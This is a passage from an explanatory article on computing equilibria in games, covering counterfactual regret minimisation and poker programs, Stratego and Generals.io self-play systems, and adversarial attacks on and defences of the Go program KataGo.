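With d actions per player, their bound on the gap is proportional to d²/√t. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improved this to √(d/t), the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With 10 actions each, this cuts the number of rounds needed by a factor of about 1,000, again ignoring constants.

The constants can be enormous, though. Zhang's method works in phases, each of which halves the guaranteed gap. With two actions per player and a 10% allowed chance of failure, the first phase lasts at least 3.9 million rounds by the paper's formulas, and it lowers the guaranteed gap only from 2, the largest possible, to 1. The proof uses conservative constants, so shorter phases might work well, but the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

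## Counterfactual regret minimisation and poker

Regret matching tracks a regret for every action, and in a game with several moves, each action is a complete plan for playing the game. Kuhn poker gives each player 64 plans, and full-size poker has far too many to list. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs regret matching separately at each information set. Variants of CFR later solved one form of two-player Texas hold'em and beat professionals at another.

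### How regret splits between information sets

Suppose the opener in Kuhn poker has the queen, and the best plan over all past rounds would have been to check and then call a bet. The opener's regret is the gain from switching to this plan. Part of this gain comes from always checking first, with the later decision left as it was in each round. The rest comes from then always calling, and it depends on how often the responder bets after a check, but not on how often the opener actually checked, because the new plan always checks.

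The counterfactual value of an action at an information set is a sum over the nodes in the set. Each term is the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to that node, multiplied by the player's expected payoff from taking the action there and then following the current strategy. CFR leaves the probabilities of the player's own earlier moves out of this calculation.

Let vₜ(I, a) be the counterfactual value of action a at information set I in round t, and let vₜ(I) be the average of these values under the player's current probabilities. After T rounds, the action's counterfactual regret is

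R(I, a) = the sum of vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I) over rounds 1 to T.

Regret matching then turns the regrets at I into the player's probabilities for the next round.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the highest counterfactual regrets at each of the player's information sets. Negative terms count as zero, because the best plan may avoid some information sets. Over T rounds, regret matching keeps each term below Δ√(AT), where Δ is the range of the payoffs and A is the largest number of actions at any information set. With N information sets, the total regret is at most ΔN√(AT), so regret per round shrinks as 1/√T and the average strategies approach equilibrium.

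In Kuhn poker Δ is 4, N is 6 and A is 2, so the bound guarantees a duality gap below 0.01 only after about 46 million rounds. CFR is much faster in practice. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two players' exploitabilities averaged 0.0082 after 100 rounds of CFR, compared with 0.4583 for players who choose at random.

### One update in Kuhn poker

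In the first round, every player chooses every action with equal probability. Consider the opener who has the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. Each possible deal has probability 1/6, and the responder bets half the time:

| Responder's card | Probability of the deal and the bet | Payoff from folding | Payoff from calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/12 | −1 | 2 |
| King | 1/12 | −1 | −2 |

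The counterfactual value of folding is −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6, and the value of calling is 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. The opener's even mix of the two is worth −1/12. Calling has a regret of 1/12 and folding has a regret of −1/12, so the opener always calls here in the second round.

The other information sets change too. If both players update at the same time, the responder always bets after a check in the second round, because the opener folded half the time in the first round, which made betting profitable with any card. The opener now always bets first with the queen and so never faces the decision in the table, but the regrets there still change because counterfactual regret ignores the probability of the opener's own first move. Folding is now worth −1/3 and calling is still worth 0, so the total regrets are −5/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling.

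The average strategy does account for the player's own earlier moves, because it weights each round's probabilities by the chance that those moves lead to the information set. The second round has a weight of zero here, so the opener's average probability of calling is still 1/2. In *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Neller and Lanctot (2013) say that the most commonly misunderstood part of CFR is that the average strategy converges to equilibrium, while the latest strategy may not.

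### Faster versions

CFR⁺ replaces regret matching with regret matching⁺, which resets negative regrets to zero. In the example, folding would have a regret of 0 instead of −5/12. CFR⁺ also updates the players alternately and gives round t a weight of t in the average, which reduces the effect of poor early strategies.

Discounted CFR, published by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm in 2019, shrinks old regrets instead of resetting them. After round t, it multiplies positive regrets by t^α/(t^α + 1) and negative ones by t^β/(t^β + 1), then adds the next round's regrets. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) uses the common settings α = 1.5 and β = 0. These settings halve negative regrets every round, but the discount after round 100 shrinks positive regrets by only about a thousandth.

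No version of CFR is fastest in every game. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues compared how long six versions took to reach set levels of exploitability in 15 games. CFR⁺ with a halved forecast came first or tied for first in 14 of 33 comparisons, more than any other version. A discounted version of CFR⁺ was the fastest on parts of no-limit hold'em but did less well elsewhere.

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite the update rules. The new rules produced the least exploitable strategies in 15 of 18 small games after 1,000 rounds, although the comparison did not include the halved forecast. Their most important feature was leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average. On games that the search had not used, removing this feature typically made the strategies about 100 times as exploitable.

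Alternating updates alone often make CFR ten to a hundred times as fast, and nobody fully understands why. A common explanation is that the player who updates second sees the opponent's new strategy, which works like a perfect forecast. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, tested this on a family of two-by-two games by giving one player the same information as a temporary forecast instead of adding it to the stored regrets. The duality gap was then 5 to 154 times as large as with alternation, so a forecast in its standard form can't be the whole explanation.

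Better hardware use has also helped. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports speedups of up to 10,000 times on a graphics processor over a standard research library's code running on an ordinary processor. That baseline is weak, since *GPU-CFR* (2026) notes that the fastest earlier graphics-processor solver was still slower than an optimised solver for ordinary processors. Faster rounds don't necessarily make larger games solvable, because a program still has to store regrets for every information set.

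### Cepheus and limit hold'em

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in three stages. A round of betting follows the private cards and each stage. In the limit version, all bets have fixed sizes.

This version has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified game with 57 million, running 2 billion rounds of CFR in less than 14 days on four processors. Each round sampled the cards instead of going through every deal, so it visited only 18,496 of the game's 1.6 trillion nodes.

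The full game was not solved until 2015, after a program called Cepheus had run CFR⁺ for 68 days on 4,800 processors. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), a reprint of the original paper, describes the game as "essentially weakly solved". It was the first competitively played game with hidden information to be solved in this sense.

"Weakly" has the same meaning as for checkers, and "essentially" means the strategy is not an exact equilibrium. Its exploitability is less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per hand. According to lecture slides from Swarthmore College, this is small enough to give Cepheus a 5% chance of beating a best-responding opponent over a lifetime of play.

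Zinkevich and colleagues estimated that a player with ten times the advantage available against Cepheus would need more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. The number of hands needed is proportional to the inverse square of the advantage, so by this rough calculation, the same certainty against Cepheus would take more than 100 million hands.

The solution also confirmed that the dealer has an advantage, worth about a tenth of a big blind per hand. The dealer acts last in every betting round except the first and, as in Kuhn poker, benefits from seeing the opponent's action before choosing.

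### Abstraction

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which gives the game more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. No computer can store a strategy for each of them. For many years, programs instead solved an abstraction, a smaller game that merges similar hands into groups called buckets and allows only a few bet sizes. They then used the solution, called a blueprint, to play the full game. If the abstraction included a bet of $100 and the opponent bet $101, the program treated the bet as $100.

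Larger abstractions usually give better strategies. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this on a shortened form of no-limit hold'em. The strategy's exploitability was 284 thousandths of a big blind per hand when they sorted the hands after the first public cards into 200 buckets, and 41 thousandths when they used 30,000 buckets.

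How a program groups hands can matter more than how many groups it uses. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) reports results for a variant of hold'em with two sets of public cards. Sorting hands into 200 groups by rank gave a strategy 1.7 times as exploitable as the one from sorting them into 20 groups by their chance of winning.

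Kevin Waugh and colleagues showed in 2009 that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy. Merging two information sets removes every plan that treats them differently, so an abstraction amounts to a payoff matrix with some rows and columns missing. In the running game, suppose the abstraction contains only Top for the row player and only Right for the column player. The row player's solution is then Top, whose worst payoff in the full game is 0, so its exploitability is 2/5.

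Restoring Bottom refines the abstraction. Against Right, Bottom earns 2 and Top earns 0, so the new solution is Bottom. But in the full game the column player can answer Bottom with Left, and the row player then loses 2. Exploitability rises to 2.4 because the row player now takes advantage of a weakness that only the abstract opponent has.

This can't happen if the abstraction keeps all of the opponent's columns, because extra rows then can't lower the row player's guarantee. In large games, however, keeping all the opponent's choices usually takes too much memory.

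Exploitability is also hard to measure, because finding a best response normally requires searching the whole game tree. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues sped up this search in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), but it remained infeasible for no-limit hold'em. Researchers therefore used a simpler counter-strategy, local best response, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that three leading programs built on abstractions lost between 3.3 and 4.7 big blinds per hand to local best response, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75.

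### Solving part of the game during play

A program can improve on its blueprint by calculating a more detailed strategy for the current subgame, which in poker consists of everything that can follow the bets made and public cards dealt so far. Chess programs have always calculated from the current position, but in a game with hidden information, the right strategy for a subgame can depend on payoffs elsewhere in the game.

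Brown and Sandholm use a coin game to show that the best strategy in a subgame can depend on payoffs outside it. The owner sees how the coin landed, but the guesser doesn't. The owner can sell the coin, which earns 0.5 if it landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails. Otherwise the guesser guesses, and the owner loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The guesser's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Whichever way the coin landed, the owner then earns the same on average by keeping it as by selling it, and the average over heads and tails is 0. If the two selling prices were swapped, the guesser would have to guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing subgame would be unchanged.

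Suppose the blueprint has the guesser play poorly, guessing heads half the time, guessing tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeiting, which pays the owner 1. It has the owner keep the coin with probability 3/4 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Naive subgame solving takes the owner's probabilities as given. Under that assumption, a kept coin is heads 60% of the time, so the guesser should always guess heads. But the owner can depart from the blueprint by selling the coin whenever it lands heads and keeping it whenever it lands tails. This earns the owner 0.75 on average, whereas the most the owner could earn against the guesser's blueprint strategy was 0.5.

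The safe version gives the owner an extra option in the subgame. Before the guess, the owner may opt out and receive what the best reply to the blueprint would earn from keeping that coin, which is 0 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The guesser then looks for a strategy that gives the owner no reason to enter the subgame instead of opting out. If the guesser never forfeits and guesses heads with probability p, keeping a head earns 1 − 2p and keeping a tail earns 2p − 1. So p must be between 1/2 and 3/4:

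| Guesser's strategy | Owner's best result with heads | Owner's best result with tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Naive solution, p = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Safe solution, p = 5/8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Optimal strategy, p = 1/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The choice p = 5/8 improves on both opt-out payoffs by the same amount. Safety guarantees only that the result is no worse than the blueprint, so the blueprint itself is also safe. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) introduced this method to save memory. A program could store only the values at the start of a subgame and rebuild a strategy from them when needed.

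The safe solution falls short of the optimum because it protects against an owner who keeps the coin when it lands heads, even though selling it earns more. Brown and Sandholm's improved method accounts for what the opponent gave up by entering the subgame. Another option is to estimate the opponent's equilibrium values and use them as the opt-out payoffs. Here those values are 0.5 and −0.5, which only p = 1/4 satisfies. But if the estimates are wrong, the result can be worse than the blueprint.

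In the poker test with 30,000 buckets, naive solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the basic safe method lowered it to 23. The best method combined both improvements and lowered it to 9. With 200 buckets, naive solving lowered exploitability from 284 to 66. It also did well in most of the other tests, but there is no way to tell from the calculation when it will fail.

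### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, solves a new subgame every time it has to act and then discards the solution, rather than relying on a blueprint. Between decisions, it keeps only the probabilities of its own possible hands and one counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold. These values serve as opt-out payoffs in the next subgame. DeepStack can update both lists without knowing the size of the opponent's bet, so it never has to round a bet to the nearest one in an abstraction.

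Subgames early in a hand are still too large to solve to the end, so DeepStack stops at a certain depth and uses a neural network to estimate the value of every hand for each player. The estimates depend on the probabilities of both players' hands, so the network has to recalculate them in each round of CFR. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random situations after the fourth public card, and another on a million after the third. By also considering only a few bet sizes, DeepStack could choose a move in less than five seconds on one graphics card. The researchers proved that the method approaches equilibrium if the estimates are accurate and CFR runs long enough, but the proof doesn't cover the restriction on bet sizes.

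In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won an average of 0.49 big blinds per hand, about ten times what professionals consider a sizeable margin. Only 11 finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. After a statistical correction for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all 11, by a statistically significant margin against ten. Local best response also lost to DeepStack, though a stronger counter-strategy might have found weaknesses.

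Libratus, built by Brown and Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opponents. It used a blueprint strategy early in each hand. Later in the hand, it solved more detailed subgames and kept the solutions consistent with the blueprint, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. When an opponent bet an amount outside the abstraction, Libratus solved a new subgame that included the bet.

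In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four of the world's best specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 0.147 big blinds per hand. Libratus also beat each of the four individually. Its margin was smaller than DeepStack's, but the two programs played different people, so the figures don't show which program was better.

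### When there are too many hidden states

These methods rely on the small number of hands a hold'em player can have. Two cards from a 52-card deck make 1,326 combinations, so DeepStack's list of the opponent's values is short, and its network can return a value for every hand each time the search reaches its depth limit. If players had 13 cards each, there would be about 635 billion possible hands. A single list of values, at four bytes each, would take 2.5 terabytes, and a search needs many such lists. Merging the hands into buckets would shorten the lists but bring back the risks of abstraction.

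Poker also has the advantage that all bets are public, so the opponents' private cards are the only thing a player doesn't know about the current position. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Most of the opponent's moves are hidden, and the number of possible positions for the opponent's pieces can grow with every move. With so little public information, a subgame as defined for poker may include almost the whole game.

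CFR can still be useful in such games. Nguyen and colleagues report that Obscuro, the first program to play Fog of War chess better than any human, uses a predictive version of CFR⁺ to find equilibria. But it can only do so on a game small enough to search, so the program can't start by listing every possible position.

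## Self-play with neural networks

Counterfactual regret minimisation stores a table of regrets, with an entry for every action at every information set. Such a table is impossible to store for a game like Stratego, where each player can arrange 40 hidden pieces in more than 10³³ ways. A neural network can replace the table, taking what the player can see as input and returning a probability for each move, even in positions that never came up in training. The usual way to train one is self-play, in which the network plays both sides of many games and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely.

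### Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play produced programs that beat the best humans at Go, where both players see everything. With hidden information, improving against the current opponent can undo earlier improvements. In Kuhn poker, if the responder always folds the queen to a bet, the opener learns to bet with every jack. The responder then learns to call with the queen, which makes these bluffs unprofitable. The opener stops bluffing, and the responder goes back to folding the queen. Each change improves a player's results against the current opponent, but after four changes both players are back where they started.

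Some learning methods can represent only a single best move in each situation. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that any such strategy is maximally exploitable in rock-paper-scissors. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of moves directly, so they can represent the right mixture. Without some correction, though, they tend to circle it, drift away from it or behave chaotically. For about a decade, researchers therefore tried to build neural versions of fictitious play, CFR and double oracle, which have convergence guarantees.

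### Double oracle and its neural form

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published the double oracle method in 2003. It keeps a short list of pure strategies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the strategies on their lists.
2. Find each player's best response to the opponent's solution, searching all the strategies of the full game.
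3. Add these best responses to the lists, or stop if neither does better than the small game's value.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with Rock, the method finishes in three rounds:

| Round | Both players' lists | Solution of the small game | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1/3 each | Nothing does better |

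Players who always chose the best response to the opponent's latest move would cycle through Rock, Paper and Scissors forever. Double oracle avoids this cycle because it keeps old strategies on the lists. When it stops, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game because no strategy outside the lists improves on it. It must stop in a finite game because every round before the last adds a new strategy.

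Double oracle saves work when it can stop before the lists grow long. In the card-guessing game, it can find the solution without adding the plan to guess 3, then 2, then 1. But it doesn't always stop early, and Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that it can need exponentially many rounds.

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which uses neural networks as the entries in the lists of strategies. The program plays the networks against each other and enters the average results in a payoff matrix, which it solves like any other small game. It then trains a new network by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with the probabilities in the solution. Each opponent plays a whole game, because changing networks halfway through would produce a different strategy. The program adds the new network to the lists, fills in the missing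 results and repeats the process.

Each round of PSRO requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem. The new network is only an approximate best response, so weaknesses that training fails to find can survive. The final strategy is a mixture of many networks. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver published in 2016, has similar drawbacks. It trains against an average of past play instead of the solution of a small game.

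### Policy gradients with a penalty

Another approach changes the training rule so that the current network itself settles down. Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, chooses the next strategy π to maximise

expected value of the moves − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The current strategy is πₜ, and ρ is a fixed reference strategy called the magnet, often one that chooses every move with equal probability. The second term pulls the strategy towards the magnet with strength α. The third term limits how far one update can move the strategy, and a larger η allows larger steps.

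If a move a has value q(a), the maximum gives it a probability proportional to

[πₜ(a) ρ(a)^(αη) e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

Setting α to 0 gives a form of multiplicative weights, under which the strategies circle the equilibrium. A positive α counteracts the circling but shifts the point where the strategies settle, moving it away from the equilibrium.

The running example shows this trade-off with a simpler penalty. Let P be the probability of Top and Q the probability of Left. Each player takes gradient steps of size s on their payoff minus a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance of their probability from 1/2. In each round, P rises by s(5Q − 2 − α(P − 1/2)) and Q falls by s(5P − 4 + α(Q − 1/2)). Both changes are zero at a resting point close to the equilibrium, P = 4/5 and Q = 2/5. As long as neither probability reaches 0 or 1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the resting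 point by (1 − sα)² + 25s². This factor is below 1 only if s is less than 2α/(25 + α²).

| Penalty strength α | Duality gap at the resting point | Step size must be below | Steps to halve the distance, at the best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.077 | about 35 |
| 0.1 | 0.0098 | 0.0080 | about 3,500 |

Weakening the penalty moves the resting point closer to equilibrium, but the step size must also shrink, because steps that were safe before would now make the strategies spiral outwards. Starting with a weak penalty and tiny steps would avoid this but take about a hundred times as long. It is more practical to start with a strong penalty and large steps, then reduce both together.

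### A test with exact exploitability

Older policy-gradient methods already have the same components. The best known, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the expected payoff, limits the size of each update and usually includes a bonus for randomness, which acts like a pull towards the uniform strategy. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that such methods had done badly in earlier comparisons only because nobody had tuned them properly.

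Those comparisons had used either very small games or matches between programs, where A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues instead wrote software that computes exact best responses in five much larger games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. One is Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and bid on how many of all the dice show a given number. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn.

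| Game | Information sets | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

The study compared seven methods. For each method and game, it tested 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. This came to 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each and took more than 345,000 processor hours. The study measured exploitability as half the duality gap.

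The three general policy-gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) did best, with roughly equal results. ESCHER, a neural version of CFR, was uncompetitive in all five games. PSRO found an exact equilibrium of Dark Hex in some runs but did poorly in three other games. NFSP and R-NaD, another regularised policy-gradient method, sometimes matched or came close to the top three but usually did worse. Matches between the trained networks gave a similar ranking.

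This is good evidence against dismissing PPO in games with hidden information, but weaker evidence that the specialised methods are worse in general. Four of the five games are closely related. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. Preliminary experiments also suggested that every method was still improving after 10 million steps. The researchers themselves tuned the methods they expected to lose, though they published the code and every run so that others can check or improve the tuning.

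### DeepNash and Ataraxos

Stratego is a harder test because it has more hidden information than poker methods can handle. DeepMind's DeepNash, which used R-NaD, won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website in April 2022. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), its opponents there were far below the top human level. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

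Sokota and colleagues are describing a rival program here, since they built a stronger one called Ataraxos. *Nature* published their results on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). One of Ataraxos's networks arranges the pieces and another chooses moves. Both learn through self-play from random starting points, without human games, and both estimate who will win. The pull towards random play weakens during training, and the move network's step size also shrinks. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the network improved fast at first, then became too predictable to learn much more and was often easy to exploit.

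A third network, the belief network, learns from the finished program's self-play games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it generates possible arrangements that fit the game so far. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 turns, using the move network for both sides, and averages the value estimates at the end. It then updates its move probabilities with one step of magnetic mirror descent and draws a move from them. With 1,000 simulated continuations, choosing a move takes about 1.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

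DeepStack had to keep a value for every hand the opponent might hold, whereas Ataraxos needs only a sample of the possibilities. The sample is based on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, and a similar assumption can make naive subgame solving fail in poker. Ataraxos reduces this danger with a term that keeps the updated strategy close to the move network. Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. When the researchers removed the term, search instead lowered the rating from 2,095 to 1,733.

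Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Self-play took a week on 16 graphics processors, and training the belief network took four days on four processors. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at the same prices. Ataraxos also needed only about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

Ataraxos's main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. It won 15 games, lost one and drew four. The series took three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He earned an extra $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. The researchers couldn't arrange a match with DeepNash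 because, according to DeepMind, its code no longer works.

### A real-time game with simpler training

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the cells near their own territory and try to capture each other's base. Both players move at the same time, every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a neural network to play the game using PPO with a bonus for randomness. They rewarded the network only for winning, and it always played against its current self, not a population of past opponents. They placed the two bases close together in early training games because a network that moves at random almost never finds a distant base.

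After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. The version that played used a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training updates. Averaging weights doesn't average strategies, so regret theory gives no reason to expect this to help. However, after early training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint, by 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network keeps some skill against styles of play that the latest one no longer faces.

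### What beating a champion proves

Results like these show that a program is strong, but not that it is close to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock wins every round against someone who always chooses scissors, but would lose every round to someone who always chooses paper.

An opponent's average result gives a lower bound on exploitability, as local best response does in poker, but the bound isn't useful if the opponent loses on average. Niemeijer won only one game in 20, so almost every level of exploitability remains possible. The series is still some evidence of low exploitability, because he had time and money to look for weaknesses and didn't find one he could use reliably, though even a champion can try only a few ideas in 20 games.

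### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed and started their adversary from a random network, which learned only from the adversary's own moves. During its search, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. It could query any position but had no access to the network's weights.

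The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers then blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group while KataGo failed to detect the danger. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing well above the level of the best humans, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

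These adversaries lose to amateurs, so their wins against KataGo show that it is very exploitable, not that it is weak overall. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the average value of the game is 0. A 97% win rate gives the adversary an average of 0.94, so KataGo's exploitability, averaged over the two colours, is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

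People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot on a public server, according to the web page *Human games*. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the other programs with the same weakness.

Go has no hidden information, so that can't explain why the ring attack works. One player must have a pure strategy that never loses, and idealised forms of self-play provably approach such play. But real training covers only a tiny fraction of positions, mostly ones that arise between two copies of the same strong player. A strong player may rarely build the positions that the ring attack needs, so the network may get little training in evaluating them correctly.

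### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training from December 2022, and the original adversary stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others, and all three failed:

| Defence | Result against a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network from December 2023 | Adversary won 91% with a different trick, when KataGo searched 512 positions per move |
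| Ring positions in training, network from May 2024 | Adversary won 56% with a larger ring, at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | Adversary won 81% with another ring, at 512 positions per move |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | Ring attacks still worked |

A different trick gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to recapture, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids it.

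The nine-round defence resembles double oracle in that each round adds a new opponent that exploits the latest network. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries, usually by a wide margin. But the new adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended network. To a human, the successful rings look like minor variations on the same idea, and novices can learn to defend against them. The networks seem to learn a response to each variation instead of the general principle. The defences did make attacks harder when KataGo searched more positions.

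The other vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which process a board through small local patches. The vision transformer has the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a network that plays only against an equal opponent may never explore the positions it misjudges. KataGo has since released stronger transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The tests by Tseng and colleagues stop at May 2024, so they don't cover these networks, but their own transformer's failure is a reason not to assume that the new design removes the weakness.

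In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that players can now beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing strange, weak-looking moves, according to 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The report doesn't name a program version or include any games, so it adds little to the controlled tests.

A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo by two games to one, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. That result is weak evidence about exploitability because Shin received a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap at about 17 points and adds that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

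### What can be measured in very large games

Researchers can compute an exact best response for Rudolph and colleagues' games, which have up to 27 million information sets, but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² positions, or for Stratego. In games as large as Go or Stratego, training an adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A useful upper bound would have to cover every possible opponent.

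A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries trained in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against their target networks. But the final adversary, which had trained for longer, beat all of these networks, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

Because exact exploitability is infeasible to compute, Tseng and colleagues propose more practical standards. A program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computing power. They also suggest, more tentatively, that a program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching for longer. KataGo falls short of the first two standards, and extra search only partly overcomes its weaknesses.

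The same kind of attack would be a stricter test of Ataraxos than matches against people. Its code is public and a full training run costs under $8,000, so other researchers could build a copy and train adversaries against it.

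## Whether a rational player should play the minimax strategy

A minimax strategy protects a player from attacks like the ones that beat KataGo, but it may win nothing extra from an opponent who plays badly. Game theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether a rational player should accept that tradeoff.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's case

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave two arguments for minimax play in 1944. One is that a player who fears that the opponent will discover their mixed strategy should choose as if they had to announce it first, and the best strategy to announce is a minimax strategy.

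The other argument is based on a hypothetical complete theory of how to play, which both players know and accept. Each can then work out what the other will do. The theory is unsatisfactory if either player would gain by departing from it, so its strategies must form an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, these are minimax strategies.

The essay *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* reconstructs the argument and states its assumptions. Suppose the row player in the running game, whose value is 2/5, believes that the column player will correctly anticipate any mixed strategy and reply rationally. No strategy can then earn the row player more than 2/5, because the column player would know that a minimax strategy concedes at most that much. The row player's own minimax strategy earns at least 2/5, so no other strategy does better.

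The reasoning is valid, but it assumes a lot about the opponent. The column player has to anticipate every departure from minimax play, including one the row player decides on at the last moment.

### The reluctant duelist

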